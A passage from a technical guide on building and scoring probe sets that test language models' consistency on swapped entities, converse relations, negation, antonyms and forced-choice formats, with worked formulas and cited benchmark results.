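Exchanging the letters A and B gives an equivalent sentence only if the sentence is a general rule. Suppose instead that A is a particular brick and B is a particular large sheet of paper, which is wider than the brick but slips easily through a crack edge first. Then "If B is wider than A, A finds it easier than B" is false, but "If A is wider than B, A finds it harder than B" is still true, because a brick even wider than the sheet could not get through.

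The problem is worse with "so" in place of "if", because each sentence then also asserts its premise. If the sentences are about two fixed objects, the original and its premise swap contradict each other. The conclusion swap doesn't rely on exchanging the letters, so it works for fixed objects as well. For example, if an elephant is wider than a mouse and therefore finds it harder to fit through cracks, the mouse finds it easier.

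Novel entities make the general reading possible because there are no facts about prindags and flubergs to draw on, so whatever follows for this pair from the premise and the rule follows for every other pair. Mathematicians reason the same way when they prove something about an arbitrary triangle and conclude that it holds for all triangles, a step logicians call universal generalisation. If the entities were real, swapping them in the premise would produce sentences such as "a mouse is wider than an elephant", and a model might get the conclusion wrong only because the premise is false.

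The models of 2020 treated the invented names as interchangeable. Zhou and colleagues tested a model on each of their 1,440 sentences with ten pairs of names, and it gave the same answer all ten times for 1,343 of them. This is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always prefers the positive word would also give the same answer whatever the names.

A tester should give a model the original and the premise swap in separate conversations, because their premises contradict each other. A model that sees both in one conversation has been told that prindags are wider than flubergs and also that they are not.

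### Ties and the published formula

Zhou and colleagues justify the operator differently. They write

Asym(P(A, B)) = P(B, A) = ¬P(A, B)

so that, for example, "B is wider than A" is supposed to be the negation of "A is wider than B". Only half of this is correct. "Wider than" is an asymmetric relation, which means that it never holds in both directions: P(A, B) → ¬P(B, A). The formula also needs the reverse, that if A is not wider than B, then B is wider than A. That fails when they are equally wide, because both comparisons are then false. It fails far more often for "parent of", another of the paper's examples, since most people are neither the parent nor the child of most other people.

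The converse does not have this weakness. The table compares it with the negation in the three possible situations.

| Situation | A harder than B | B easier than A (converse) | B not harder than A (negation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracks are harder for A | true | true | true |
| Equally hard for both | false | false | true |
| Cracks are harder for B | false | false | false |

Applying the formula literally would produce a bad variant. Replacing "B is wider than A" with "A is not wider than B", and "easier" with "not harder", turns the premise swap into "if A is not wider than B, A does not find it harder than B". This is the inverse of the axiom, which does not follow from the axiom itself. A thick brick may be no wider than a sheet of paper and still be harder to fit through the crack. Zhou and colleagues' sentences avoid this mistake because they replace "harder" with "easier" and so use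 the converse.

The formula also doesn't cover many of the axioms. Twenty of the 60 axioms from 2020 compare materials, as in "A is made out of glass and B is made out of stone". Swapping A and B gives "B is made out of glass and A is made out of stone", which is not the negation of the original, since both things might be wooden. But the proof by exchanging letters still works, because the premise can be any condition on x and y. The proof requires only that the comparative in the conclusion has a converse.

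### What each swap tests

The premise swap changes the right answer but leaves the second half of the sentence unchanged. A model that ignores the premise will therefore give the same answer both times and get one of the two wrong.

The conclusion swap keeps the premise the same and changes which entity the conclusion describes. It can reveal a model that associates "wider" with "harder" but doesn't track which entity is wider. Such a model will fill in "harder" whether the conclusion is about A or B, so one of its two answers must be wrong.

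The two swaps produce the same sentence with different names. Exchanging A and B throughout one swap, "A is wider than B, so B finds it easier than A", gives the other, "B is wider than A, so A finds it easier than B". RICA's 24 variants therefore contain only 16 different sentence patterns, eight of which occur twice. The swaps are informative because of what each changes relative to the original. If a tester drew new random names for every variant, the two swaps would be indistinguishable, so the original and both swaps should use the same pair of names, such as "prindag" and "fluberg".

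### The fourth order

RICA leaves out the order in which the entities trade places in both halves:

"B is wider than A, so B finds it harder to slip through cracks than A"

With two swaps, k = 2 and the right word is "harder" again. The sentence is simply the original with the names exchanged, so it adds no new pattern, but it is a useful control. Suppose that a tester uses the plain letters A and B, and that a model answers "easier" whenever B comes first in either half. It would get all three of RICA's orders right and fail only on the fourth. The fourth order also balances small sets. In three orders, an unnegated wording calls for "easier" twice and "harder" once, and the fourth makes it two of each. (In the full set of 24, negation and antonyms already take care of this.)

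A model can still get all four orders right with a shortcut, because every premise in the cracks set uses the word "wider". It can check whether the same name comes first in both halves of the sentence, and answer "harder" if it does and "easier" if it doesn't. A writer can prevent this by also using the converse, "narrower", in the premise. "B is narrower than A" is equivalent to "A is wider than B", so the correct answer in "B is narrower than A, so A finds it ____ to slip through cracks than B" is "harder", even though different names come first in the two halves.

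### Where a swap does not work

A swap requires two entities, which rules out statements about only one, such as RICA's axioms about time. The relation between the entities must also have a direction. "Married to" is symmetric, meaning it holds between B and A whenever it holds between A and B, so swapping the names doesn't change the statement's meaning.

No comparative conclusion can follow from a symmetric premise. Suppose there were a rule that if x is married to y, x is more patient than y. Swapping the letters gives the rule that if y is married to x, y is more patient than x. Any married couple would satisfy both premises, so each spouse would have to be more patient than the other, which is impossible. A tester can still use a symmetric relation by asking whether A is married to B and whether B is married to A. Swapping the names preserves the answer, so a model should reply to both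 questions in the same way.

Some relations lie in between, because they can run both ways but need not. Under one of RICA's axioms, if A has a crush on B, A finds it harder to relax around B. If this means harder than B finds it around A, a mutual crush would make each of them less relaxed than the other, which is impossible. The swapped sentence is still equivalent to the original, but the rule they both express fails in this case. "A is B's doctor" has the same problem when two doctors treat each other. A writer can avoid it by adding "and not the other way round" to the premise.

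### Reversing relations learned in training

Researchers have recently tested direction on many relations besides comparatives. Some of these tests ask about facts or word meanings that a model has to remember from its training. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tests recall of symmetric relations, where both orders express the same fact. For example, the model OLMo2-13B recognised that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul, but not that Raul, his much less well-known brother, has a sibling named Diego.

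Ai2 has published the training text of its OLMo models, so He and colleagues could count how often each name occurs in it. They chose pairs with one frequent name (at least 100,000 occurrences) and one rare name (up to 1,000). They then asked the larger OLMo2-32B about each pair in both orders, for example whether A is married to B and whether B is married to A. In 1,005 pairs of spouses, the model recognised 71% of the marriages when the question began with the frequent name and 45% when it began with the rare one. For siblings, the figures were 79% and 68%. For places that share a border, the model recognised only about 14% of the facts in either order. When both names were frequent, the gap disappeared for all four relations in the study.

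He and colleagues suspect that famous people mostly appear as the subjects of sentences, so the model has seen that order more often in training. But they asked only about true facts, so a model that was more likely to answer "yes" after a famous name would produce the same gap. Either way, the result is another reason to use invented names, because the model has seen neither name before.

Part–whole relations have a direction, so the right answer changes when the question is reversed. Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, asked models, for example, whether the wheel is a part of the car and, if the answer was correct, whether the car is a part of the wheel. They counted a pair as known only if the model got both right. GPT-4, by now an old model, met this standard for 69% of about 1,000 pairs from ConceptNet, and for 66% when it judged statements as true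 or false instead of answering questions. Smaller Llama 2 models did much worse.

GPT-4 was far better at naming parts than at keeping them the right way round. When Proietti and Lenci had it list the parts of objects, 97.5% of the parts in a sample of 300 objects were correct. Tested on parts from its own lists, however, it got both directions right for only 81% of the pairs with questions and 75% with statements. (Proietti and Lenci call the property they test antisymmetry, but their formula, P(x, y) → ¬P(y, x), defines asymmetry. An antisymmetric relation, such as "less than or equal to" between numbers, can hold both ways if x and y are identical.)

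*Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka, October 2026) compared symmetric and asymmetric relations in a single test. The researchers showed 17 models pairs of glosses, or dictionary definitions, without the words they define, and asked how the two were related. The relation could be between opposites (day and night), a kind and its wider category (bird and animal), or a whole and its part. For the last two, a model also had to say which was which. Every pair appeared in both orders. The label should stay the same for opposites and change to its converse for the other relations. The table gives the average results for prompts without examples.

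| Relation | Right in both orders | Right in one order only | Consistent but wrong | Wrong and inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 50% | 21% | 1% | 28% |
| Kind and category | 22% | 39% | 13% | 27% |
| Whole and part | 3% | 18% | 27% | 52% |

The kind–category row contains the clearest errors of direction. Among the pairs that models got right in only one order, 68% received the same label in both orders, as if a bird were a kind of animal and an animal a kind of bird. The errors in the whole–part row have a different cause, as models usually failed to recognise the relation at all and most often mistook it for kind–category.

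These scores, which include those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, are low for 2026. Luna did as well as any model on kinds and categories, with an F1 score of 0.72. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the pairs of a given type and mislabels fewer other pairs as that type.) On wholes and parts, Luna scored 0.01, while a small classifier working from embeddings reached 0.31, so the definitions do contain usable information. But Cao and colleagues switched reasoning off and allowed only a one-digit answer, which makes the task harder than most uses of these models. They also had no human scores for comparison, and only 78 of the 3,069 pairs were opposites, so the scores for that symmetric relation are rough.

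### Reversing relations stated in the text

Each premise in the cracks set states who is wider, so a model doesn't have to remember it. Tests that also state the relation in the text are therefore a closer comparison.

Contradiction is symmetric. If sentence P contradicts sentence Q, they cannot both be true, so Q contradicts P. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) checked whether models from 2023 and 2024 respected this symmetry for sentences from mathematics papers. Of 495 pairs that the models had labelled as contradictions, 49 lost that label when the sentences were swapped. (The paper also gives the total as 5 × 93, which is 465, but the share is about one in ten either way.) Human annotators of an earlier collection of sentence pairs were less consistent than the models, so human judgments are not a safe standard here.

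Efeoglu and Paschke tested five small open models on converse relations such as "child" and "father", using 5,457 sentences from two collections, FewRel and TekGen. For example, one sentence mentions the physicist Niels Bohr and his son Aage. The model has to choose the relation from Aage to Niels, and then from Niels to Aage. Its options are "child", "father" and an unrelated third relation. Direction affected the scores, but not consistently. On FewRel, the models averaged 35 points in one direction and 54 in the other. On TekGen, the two directions were about equal (56 and 55). When the researchers replaced the names in TekGen with XXX and YYY, the averages changed to 60 and 47, and the direction that had been harder on FewRel was now the easier one.

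The wording of the questions may explain part of this. The answer key gives "child" as the relation from Aage to Niels, presumably because Aage is Niels's child. But some of the prompts define "child" as "subject has object as biological, foster, and/or adoptive child". If Aage is the subject, this definition would make Niels his son, so "father" would be the better answer, and a model that followed the definition would be marked wrong. Bare labels can cause this ambiguity in any test of converse relations, whereas a full sentence such as "A is wider than B" makes the direction clear.

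Larger models do well when the relations are clear. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 open models two facts about three people and asked about a relation that followed from them. For example, one pair of facts was that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol. The tasks included family trees and age comparisons. On most tasks, models with more than about ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) answered reliably, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. The models in Efeoglu and Paschke's study are all below that size.

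Qin and colleagues also studied how the models store such facts. As a model processes text, it produces pairs of internal signals, each made up of a key, which determines when the model retrieves a piece of information, and a value, which is the information itself. The team found that some pairs mapped names to places in the family tree, and that a separate group mapped places back to names. They then changed only the second group, so that Alice's place mapped to Daisy. The model still answered Beth when asked for Alice's daughter, but it answered Daisy when asked for Beth's mother.

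The researchers introduced this fault deliberately, so it isn't evidence of how often models make such mistakes on their own. It does show that a relation and its converse can depend on separate parts of what a model has stored. A model can therefore answer correctly in one direction and incorrectly in the other, even when the text has just stated the fact.

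## Checking that the variants are really equivalent

The counting rule gives every variant a right word, but it does not guarantee that the variants make the same claim. Testers therefore have to check that they do before calling a model inconsistent.

### Ties

The most common fault in the cracks set comes from the word "not". When two things try to slip through a crack, there are three possible cases, and the table shows which conclusions are true in each.

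| Conclusion | Harder for A | Equally hard | Easier for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finds it harder than B | true | false | false |
| A does not find it easier than B | true | true | false |
| A finds it easier than B | false | false | true |
| A does not find it harder than B | false | true | true |

Two conclusions are equivalent only if their rows match. The first two rows differ in the middle column. If d is the difficulty for A minus the difficulty for B, "harder" means d > 0, while "not easier" means d ≥ 0, which includes ties (d = 0).

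Half of the 24 variants have a "not" in this position, so the set is really two sets of twelve. In the first set, the claim is that cracks are harder for wider things. In the second, it is only that cracks are not easier for them. Someone who thinks width makes no difference could consistently accept all of the second set and reject all of the first.

### Why a forced choice still has one best answer

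The fault matters less than it might because the model has only two words to choose from. For example, one probe reads "A is wider than B, so A does not find it ____ to slip through cracks than B", with the options "easier" and "harder". According to the axiom, slipping through cracks is harder for A, which is the case in the first column of the table. "Not easier" is then true and "not harder" is false, so "easier" is the right word. Both options would be true in a tie, but the axiom rules ties out.

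The right word may still sound odd, even though it is the better of the two options. A speaker who knows that A finds the cracks harder would normally say so, and "does not find it easier" may suggest that the two are about equal.

The answer key is therefore sound, so a tester can use it to count correct answers. The tester needs more care before claiming that a model has contradicted itself. Suppose a model judges each sentence separately as true or false. If it accepts "A finds it harder" and rejects "A does not find it easier", it has contradicted itself. If it instead accepts "A does not find it easier" and rejects "A finds it harder", it has made a mistake about cracks, but the answers are compatible because A could find it neither harder nor easier.

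### Three kinds of opposites

"Harder" and "easier" are not perfect opposites because two things can be equally hard. Many pairs of antonyms have a similar gap, so *Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2025), a test of how well models understand negation, distinguishes three kinds of antonyms. The names below are the common ones in logic and linguistics.

| Kind | Example | Can both be true? | Can both be false? | Safe rewrite |
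|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | even, odd | no | no | "seven is odd" becomes "seven is not even" |
| Gradable | happy, sad | no | yes | none for the plain adjectives |
| Converse | fit into, contain | no | yes | "A can fit into B" becomes "B can contain A" |

Every whole number is either even or odd, so "not odd" means "even". Gradable opposites such as "happy" and "sad" are the two ends of a scale, and someone in the middle is neither, so "not happy" does not mean "sad". A quick way to tell the two kinds apart is to put the pair into "neither ... nor". "The soup is neither hot nor cold" makes sense, but "the number is neither even nor odd" does not.

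"Hard" and "easy" are gradable too, since a task can be neither. With comparatives, the only middle case is a tie. Comparatives also come in converse pairs, so "A is harder than B" can be safely rewritten as "B is easier than A", even when the plain adjectives have no safe rewrite.

Converse opposites, such as "fit into" and "contain", describe the same relation from opposite sides. Swapping them preserves the meaning only if the sentence makes clear what it compares. Zhou and colleagues turn "A is more likely to fit into B" into "A is less likely to contain B". This works if the first sentence means that A is more likely to fit into B than B is to fit into A. Since "x fits into y" amounts to "y contains x", B is then more likely to contain A than A is to contain B, which is what the second sentence claims. But a reader might take the first sentence to mean that A is more likely to fit into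 B than some larger object is. The second sentence is then not equivalent, because it compares how well the two objects could hold B, not how well they fit into it. Writing out the part after "than" removes the problem.

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) makes similar distinctions. It separates immediate antonyms, which have no degrees between them, from polar antonyms, which do, and adds mid antonyms, which lie between two poles as "lukewarm" lies between "hot" and "cold". It also separates negation by a word such as "not" from negation by a prefix or suffix ("un-", "-less") and from words that are negative in themselves, such as "refuse" and "lack".

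When Petcu and colleagues generated test data, they treated negation by prefix and negation by "not" as always equivalent. That is true of "impossible" and "not possible", but much more doubtful for "unhappy" and "not happy".

### Why "not unhappy" need not mean "happy"

Logicians call two statements contradictories if exactly one of them must be true, and contraries if they cannot both be true but can both be false. "Happy" and "not happy" are contradictories. Linguists disagree about whether "happy" and "unhappy" are contradictories or contraries. Tessler and Franke (2020) quote a speaker who distinguishes "unhappy" from "not happy": "I don't even think I was unhappy, just not happy".

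Linglib's *Antonymy*, part of a library of formalised linguistic theories, sets out the two possibilities. Let d be how happy someone is.

- With one threshold θ, a person is happy if d > θ and unhappy otherwise. "Not unhappy" then means d > θ, which is the same as "happy".
- With two thresholds, a lower one θ₁ and a higher one θ₂, a person is unhappy below θ₁ and happy above θ₂. "Not unhappy" then covers everyone from θ₁ upwards, including people in the gap who are not happy either.

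If the thresholds are at −2 and 2, for example, someone at 0 is not unhappy but is not happy.

The linguist Laurence Horn, among others, defends the traditional two-threshold view. Krifka (2007) argues against it in *Negated Antonyms*. On Krifka's account, the literal meanings of "happy" and "unhappy" divide the whole scale between them, and the gap comes from how people use the words. Speakers avoid both words in borderline cases, where a listener might draw the line elsewhere. Choosing the longer "not unhappy" over "happy" also suggests that the simpler word does not quite fit.

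A test builder does not have to settle this dispute. On either account, a listener who hears "not unhappy" has good reason not to conclude "happy", so a model's failure to draw that conclusion is not evidence that it misunderstands negation. So and colleagues considered using double negatives as paraphrases, for example turning "was honoured to meet" into "was not unhappy to meet", but left them out because they did not always preserve the meaning.

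People can also read more into a negation than it literally means. *Asymmetric inference towards the antonym* (2017) gives the example "Peter is not tall", which can mean only that he isn't tall, or that he is rather short. Asking people to check the variants is therefore not enough, because they might approve "not tall" and "short" as equivalent, although a man of average height is neither tall nor short.

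### What "not" applies to

The effect of "not" also depends on its scope, the part of the sentence it negates. Thunder-NUBench, a benchmark by So and colleagues, tests whether models understand scope. Each item has a sentence and four options, and the model has to pick the option that negates the whole sentence. Here is a shortened version of one item, for the sentence "Chromosome 2, which spans over 242 million base pairs, is the second-largest".

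| Option | Example |
|---|---|
| Standard negation (the right answer) | Chromosome 2, which spans over 242 million base pairs, is not the second-largest |
| Local negation | Chromosome 2, which does not span over 242 million base pairs, is the second-largest |
| Contradiction | Chromosome 2 is the smallest |
| Paraphrase | Chromosome 2 is the second-biggest |

Standard negation reverses the main claim, while local negation reverses only a subordinate part. So and colleagues' "contradictions" are usually what logicians call contraries. For example, "chromosome 2 is the smallest" and "chromosome 2 is the second-largest" cannot both be true, but they could both be false.

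Sentences with "and" are easy to negate incorrectly. The negation of "He submitted the report and attended the meeting" is that he did not submit the report or did not attend the meeting. "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting" is too strong, because he might have attended but not submitted the report. The "and" must stay, however, when it joins things that are described in combination. A musical style that does not fuse samba, funk and rock might still contain all three, so the negation of "The style fuses samba, funk and rock" cannot be split into claims about each genre.

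People find these distinctions difficult. Eleven fluent English speakers each answered 50 of the items, and their accuracy ranged from 58% to 96%, with a mean of 78%. The best models of 2025 beat this average. Given the same step-by-step instructions and no worked examples, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 93.6% on the full test of 1,261 items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 91.5%. Given only a short definition of standard negation, they scored 88.1% and 87.6%, so some of their errors probably came from misunderstanding what the task meant by "negation".

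Smaller models did much worse, and their wrong choices were mostly local negations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got nearly half the items wrong under the step-by-step instructions, and 71% of those errors were local negations. When the sentence joined two main clauses, 56% of its answers negated only one of them. Language models also often negated the wrong part of a sentence when writing negations, even with explicit instructions, which is why So and colleagues wrote the standard and local negations by hand. Models used to write negation variants for a probe set are likely to make the same mistake.

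In the cracks set, adding "not" to both the premise and the conclusion would give the inverse of the axiom, which does not follow from it. *I'm Not Mad* (Jiang, Bosselut and colleagues, 2021) gives an everyday example of the same problem, where negating a premise does not automatically negate what people infer from it. Someone who puts a potato in the oven probably wants to make dinner, but someone who doesn't may want to make dinner too, perhaps in the microwave.

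Jiang and colleagues put "not" in the same place in every sentence, after the subject, and had workers remove results that were awkward or impossible to interpret. Their collection also includes "commonsense contradictions" that contain no negative word, such as eating a hamburger and eating a salad. These are not contraries, since a person can eat both. Anyone who takes opposites from an existing collection therefore has to check what "contradiction" means in that collection.

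### Negative questions

Chat models usually receive probes as questions, and negative questions add another ambiguity because "Yes" and "No" can each have two opposite meanings. In reply to "Is the ground not wet?", "Yes" can mean "right, it isn't wet" or "yes, it is wet", and "No" can mean "no, it isn't wet" or "that's wrong, it is wet".

Gu and Chen include this question in their test, with "No" as the correct answer when the ground is wet. If a model answers "Yes", as in "yes, it is wet", it has the facts right but is marked wrong.

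Many negative questions also invite agreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tests inferences such as the one from "Savir is probably going to be at the party" to "Savir might be at the party". This inference is valid, so the literal answer to "Is it not correct that Savir might be at the party?" is "No". But many English speakers would hear the question as a request for confirmation and reply "Yes".

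Hasan and colleagues compared this form with one that uses a negative adjective, as in "Is it incorrect that ...?", which does not invite agreement in the same way. Accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between questions that mean the same. The two forms have the same right answers, so a general preference for "yes" or "no" would not by itself explain such gaps. One possible cause, which they discuss, is that a model may agree with the questioner instead of answering literally.

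The simplest remedy is to avoid bare yes-or-no answers, for example by asking the model to choose between "the ground is wet" and "the ground is not wet". If the task needs a yes or a no, "Is it false that the ground is wet?" is clearer.

### How builders have checked their sets

Zhou and colleagues had crowd workers check 10,000 of their generated statements. Two workers saw each statement beside a copy with the opposite comparative word and chose the one that fitted common sense. When they disagreed, as they did on about 2,500 pairs, three more workers voted. The workers' choices reversed about 300 statements, or 3% of the total.

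Agreement was 0.72 in the first round and 0.52 in the second, which Zhou and colleagues report as Fleiss' kappa. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The lower figure for the second round is to be expected, because that round contained only pairs that people had already disagreed on. The first round's 0.72 is harder to explain. With two options, chance agreement is at least 50%. If two workers disagreed on 2,500 of 10,000 pairs, they agreed on 75%, and kappa could be at most (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.5. A kappa of 0.72 would allow no more than about 1,400 disagreements. Either the 2,500 pairs include something other than disagreements between two workers, or 0.72 is closer to the share of pairs they agreed on.

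The design also made workers choose between options such as "A does not find it easier" and "A does not find it harder". They could pick the better one but could not report that both would be true in a tie, so the check tested whether the expected word was right, not whether the variants were equivalent. The right words in a probe set also depend on one another, so if workers reverse one variant and leave the rest alone, the set contradicts itself.

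A native speaker checked 500 generated statements and found faults of grammar or fluency in 4. To check difficulty, 20 volunteers answered a sample of about 130 probes. Their majority answers were right on 91.7% of these, so the majority disagreed with the answer key on about 11. The volunteers' agreement with one another was 0.768. Some of the 11 disagreements may be slips by the volunteers and others errors in the key, so a model that scored 92% on these probes would not necessarily be worse than one that scored 100%.

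Gu and Chen checked their 350 sets themselves. Before adding the rewrites, they reviewed every base question for correct logic, a clear right answer and obvious grammar problems. They then checked whether each rewrite preserved or reversed the answer as intended. They looked at each answer individually instead of swapping "yes" and "no", because a question whose answer is "cannot be determined" keeps that answer when a "not" is added. They did not measure agreement between annotators, so a reader cannot tell how often a second person would have chosen a different answer.

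In So and colleagues' review, nobody checked their own sentences. Reviewers discussed doubtful cases at regular meetings, and the team rechecked its earlier work whenever the guidelines changed. The final edit rates were 1.8% for the training pairs, 3.1% for the hand-written negations in the test, and 10.6% for the contradictions and paraphrases, which GPT-4o had drafted. Some of GPT-4o's errors may have come from its prompt, which includes "Some people are dying" as an example of a contradiction of "All people are dying", although the second sentence implies the first.

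In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) made a much larger check with a model as judge. They inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions such as "What is the capital of India?" OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna judged each negated question on three criteria, and they dropped any question that failed one. Three of the researchers independently judged a sample of 240.

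| Criterion | Share the model rejected | All three people agreed | Majority agreed with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question is grammatical | 1.0% | 99.6% | 96.7% |
| The negation has one clear meaning | 5.1% | 98.8% | 90.4% |
| The negation covers the whole original claim | 16.9% | 77.1% | 84.6% |

The judge rejected 21,708 of 126,756 questions (17.1%). Most of the rejections were due to scope, and 84% of the scope failures contained "never". "What is never the capital of India?" is about all times, whereas the original question is about the present. If the four expressions were equally common, the judge rejected more than half of the questions with "never". This is a reason to use only plain "not" in the cracks set.

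The human sample shows where such a judge is unreliable. No rejection for ambiguity had the support of a majority of the researchers, so the model was discarding questions that people found clear. This loses usable questions but does little harm to the test. The researchers were divided on scope, so the model's acceptances and rejections on that criterion are both less certain.

### A checking procedure

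These experiences suggest working out the truth conditions first and asking people second. A builder can do this in four steps:

1. List the possible cases. For a comparison, these are more, equal and less. For a paraphrase, add any case in which the old and new phrases might come apart.
2. Mark each variant true or false in every case. Only variants with the same pattern are equivalent.
3. Ask several people who did not write the variants to judge them without seeing the answer key. Give them one sentence and one case at a time, and let them answer "can't tell".
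4. Reword or drop a variant that fails. If people reject the axiom itself, relabel or drop the whole set.

When people's judgments differ from the table, the builder has to find out why. A single objection may be a slip, since individual accuracy on Thunder-NUBench went as low as 58%. If several people object to the same sentence, it probably has a second reading that the table doesn't cover.

"A does not find it easier to slip through cracks than B" is true if A finds it harder or if both find it equally hard. The original is true only if A finds it harder, so the two sentences aren't equivalent. The builder can check that readers interpret the variant this way by asking, "Suppose A and B find it equally hard. Is this sentence true?" One repair is "A finds it less easy to slip through cracks than B", which is false in a tie. If the builder wants to keep the "not", the negated variants can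 form a separate set of twelve.

The second example, "A is worse at fitting into openings than B", passes the same three cases if "openings" means cracks. But openings come in other shapes, so the list needs another case, in which A is a sheet of card and B is a pencil. The card is wider, but it fits edge first through a slot too narrow for the pencil, while only the pencil fits into a small round hole. If the opening is that hole, the paraphrase is true and the original is false. Readers might well miss this, because nothing in the invented names suggests a flat object. Changing "openings" to "narrow slots" makes the two sentences equivalent again.

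## Putting the set to a model and scoring the answers

A finished probe set is a list of sentences, each paired with a correct word. The tester then has to turn them into a task the model can do, and the choice of task affects the result.

### Five ways of asking

The table shows the original cracks sentence in five formats.

| Method | What the model receives | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Masked word | A is wider than B, so A finds it ____ to slip through cracks than B | a higher probability for "harder" than for "easier" |
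| Sentence probability | the whole sentence with "harder", and again with "easier" | a higher probability for the first sentence |
| Entailment | "A is wider than B" and, as a second sentence, "A finds it harder to slip through cracks than B" | the label "entailment" |
| Yes or no | "A is wider than B. Does A find it harder than B to slip through cracks?" | yes |
| Stated probability | "A is wider than B. What is the probability that A finds it harder than B to slip through cracks?" | a number close to 1 |

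Zhou and colleagues used the first three in 2020. The masked-word method suits models such as BERT, and the tester ignores any other word the model might have put in the blank. GPT-2 predicts text from left to right, so the team compared whole sentences instead. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

P(w₁ w₂ ... wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × ... × P(wₙ | w₁ ... wₙ₋₁)

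The two sentences are identical up to the comparative word, so the earlier factors cancel out and the result depends only on that word and what follows it. Both methods measure how likely a text is, which depends partly on how common its words are. This is another reason to balance the set between positive and negative words.

For the entailment method, the team split each probe at "so" and gave the two halves to versions of RoBERTa and BART trained on MNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs. These models choose between "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first), "contradiction" (the two conflict) and "neutral" (neither). The right label was "entailment" if the conclusion had the right comparative word and "contradiction" if it had the wrong one. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, but both models did much worse because they mostly answered "neutral",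 which was never right. With the other two methods, models did about as well as guessing.

A strict reader could defend the answer "neutral", because the conclusion about cracks follows from the premise only with the help of the axiom. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the models still mostly answered "neutral" when Zhou and colleagues added the missing fact to some of the premises (for example, that glass is more transparent than stone). A tester can ignore "neutral" and compare the probabilities of the other two labels to see which one such a model favors.

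Chat models reply in text, so the tester has to extract an answer from it. Gu and Chen asked for "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined" on a final line beginning with "Answer:", and a program searched for that line. Only five replies in the study were unreadable. The third option can cause the same trouble as "neutral". GPT-5.4, set to high reasoning effort, wrongly chose it for 119 of 250 questions about words like "all" and "some".

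The last method is to ask the model for a number. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models for the probability that the answer to a question was "Yes", as one decimal between 0 and 1. This number is different from the probabilities in the first two methods. For example, a model might be almost certain to write "0.5", even though "0.5" means that it has no idea whether the answer is "Yes".

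### Four scores

Suppose there are N probe sets with m variants each, and let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Item accuracy is the average of c over all the probes:

item accuracy = (1 / Nm) × Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ

The set-level score multiplies the values within each set before averaging, so one wrong answer reduces the whole set to 0:

set-level score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ₁ × cᵢ₂ × ... × cᵢₘ)

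If the model gives probabilities for the two comparative words, the tester can also measure how strongly it prefers the right one. Zhou and colleagues used a confidence ratio for this:

confidence ratio = (p_right − p_wrong) / (p_right + p_wrong)

The ratio runs from −1 to 1. If a model gives "harder" a probability of 0.06 and "easier" 0.02, and "harder" is right, the ratio is 0.04 / 0.08 = 0.5. A model can average 0 by giving the two words equal probabilities in every probe, or by giving one of them a much higher probability each time and being wrong half the time. The models of 2020 averaged about 0 for the second reason. Averaging the absolute value of the ratio would distinguish the two cases.

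Agreement measures whether answers fit together, whatever the truth. The words themselves cannot be compared directly, since "harder" in one variant may mean the same as "easier" in another. The tester first works out what each answer implies about wide things. With two options, each answer either follows the axiom or reverses it, so two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong. If r of the m answers are right, the share of pairs that agree is

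agreement = [r(r − 1) + (m − r)(m − r − 1)] / [m(m − 1)]

Here is how four models would score on a single set of 24.

| Answers | Item accuracy | Agreement | Set-level result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 100% | 100% | pass |
| All wrong | 0% | 100% | fail |
| Always the positive word | 50% | 48% | fail |
| One mistake | 96% | 92% | fail |

Agreement is not enough by itself, because a model that always applies the axiom backwards gets full marks, as the second row shows. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found something similar in practice, where models whose answers were very stable across paraphrases were often inaccurate.

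The set-level score has the opposite weakness. Gu and Chen call theirs "family consistency", but it measures accuracy on whole sets. Every answer must match the answer key, so a model that is consistently wrong also fails. To measure contradictions, a tester should count the sets with both right and wrong answers, and report the sets with no right answers separately.

### The effect of set size

A longer set gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model has item accuracy a and its errors are independent, it gets all m variants in a set right with probability aᵐ.

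| Item accuracy | Sets of 5 | Sets of 8 | Sets of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 66% | 29% |
| 98% | 90% | 85% | 62% |
| 99% | 95% | 92% | 79% |

If errors are independent, a model that is right 95% of the time would pass only 29% of sets with 24 variants (0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29), and one that is right 99% of the time would pass 79%. A four-point difference in accuracy becomes a fifty-point difference in sets passed. Zhou and colleagues' volunteers averaged 85% individually, so a typical volunteer would pass about one set in fifty (0.85²⁴ ≈ 0.02).

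Errors are rarely independent in practice, since a model that misinterprets "be blocked by" in one variant will probably do so in others. Whatever the pattern of errors, for sets of m items and an item accuracy of a, the set-level score must lie between 1 − m(1 − a), or zero if that is negative, and a. For sets of 24 and an item accuracy of 95%, the score can be anywhere from 0% to 95%.

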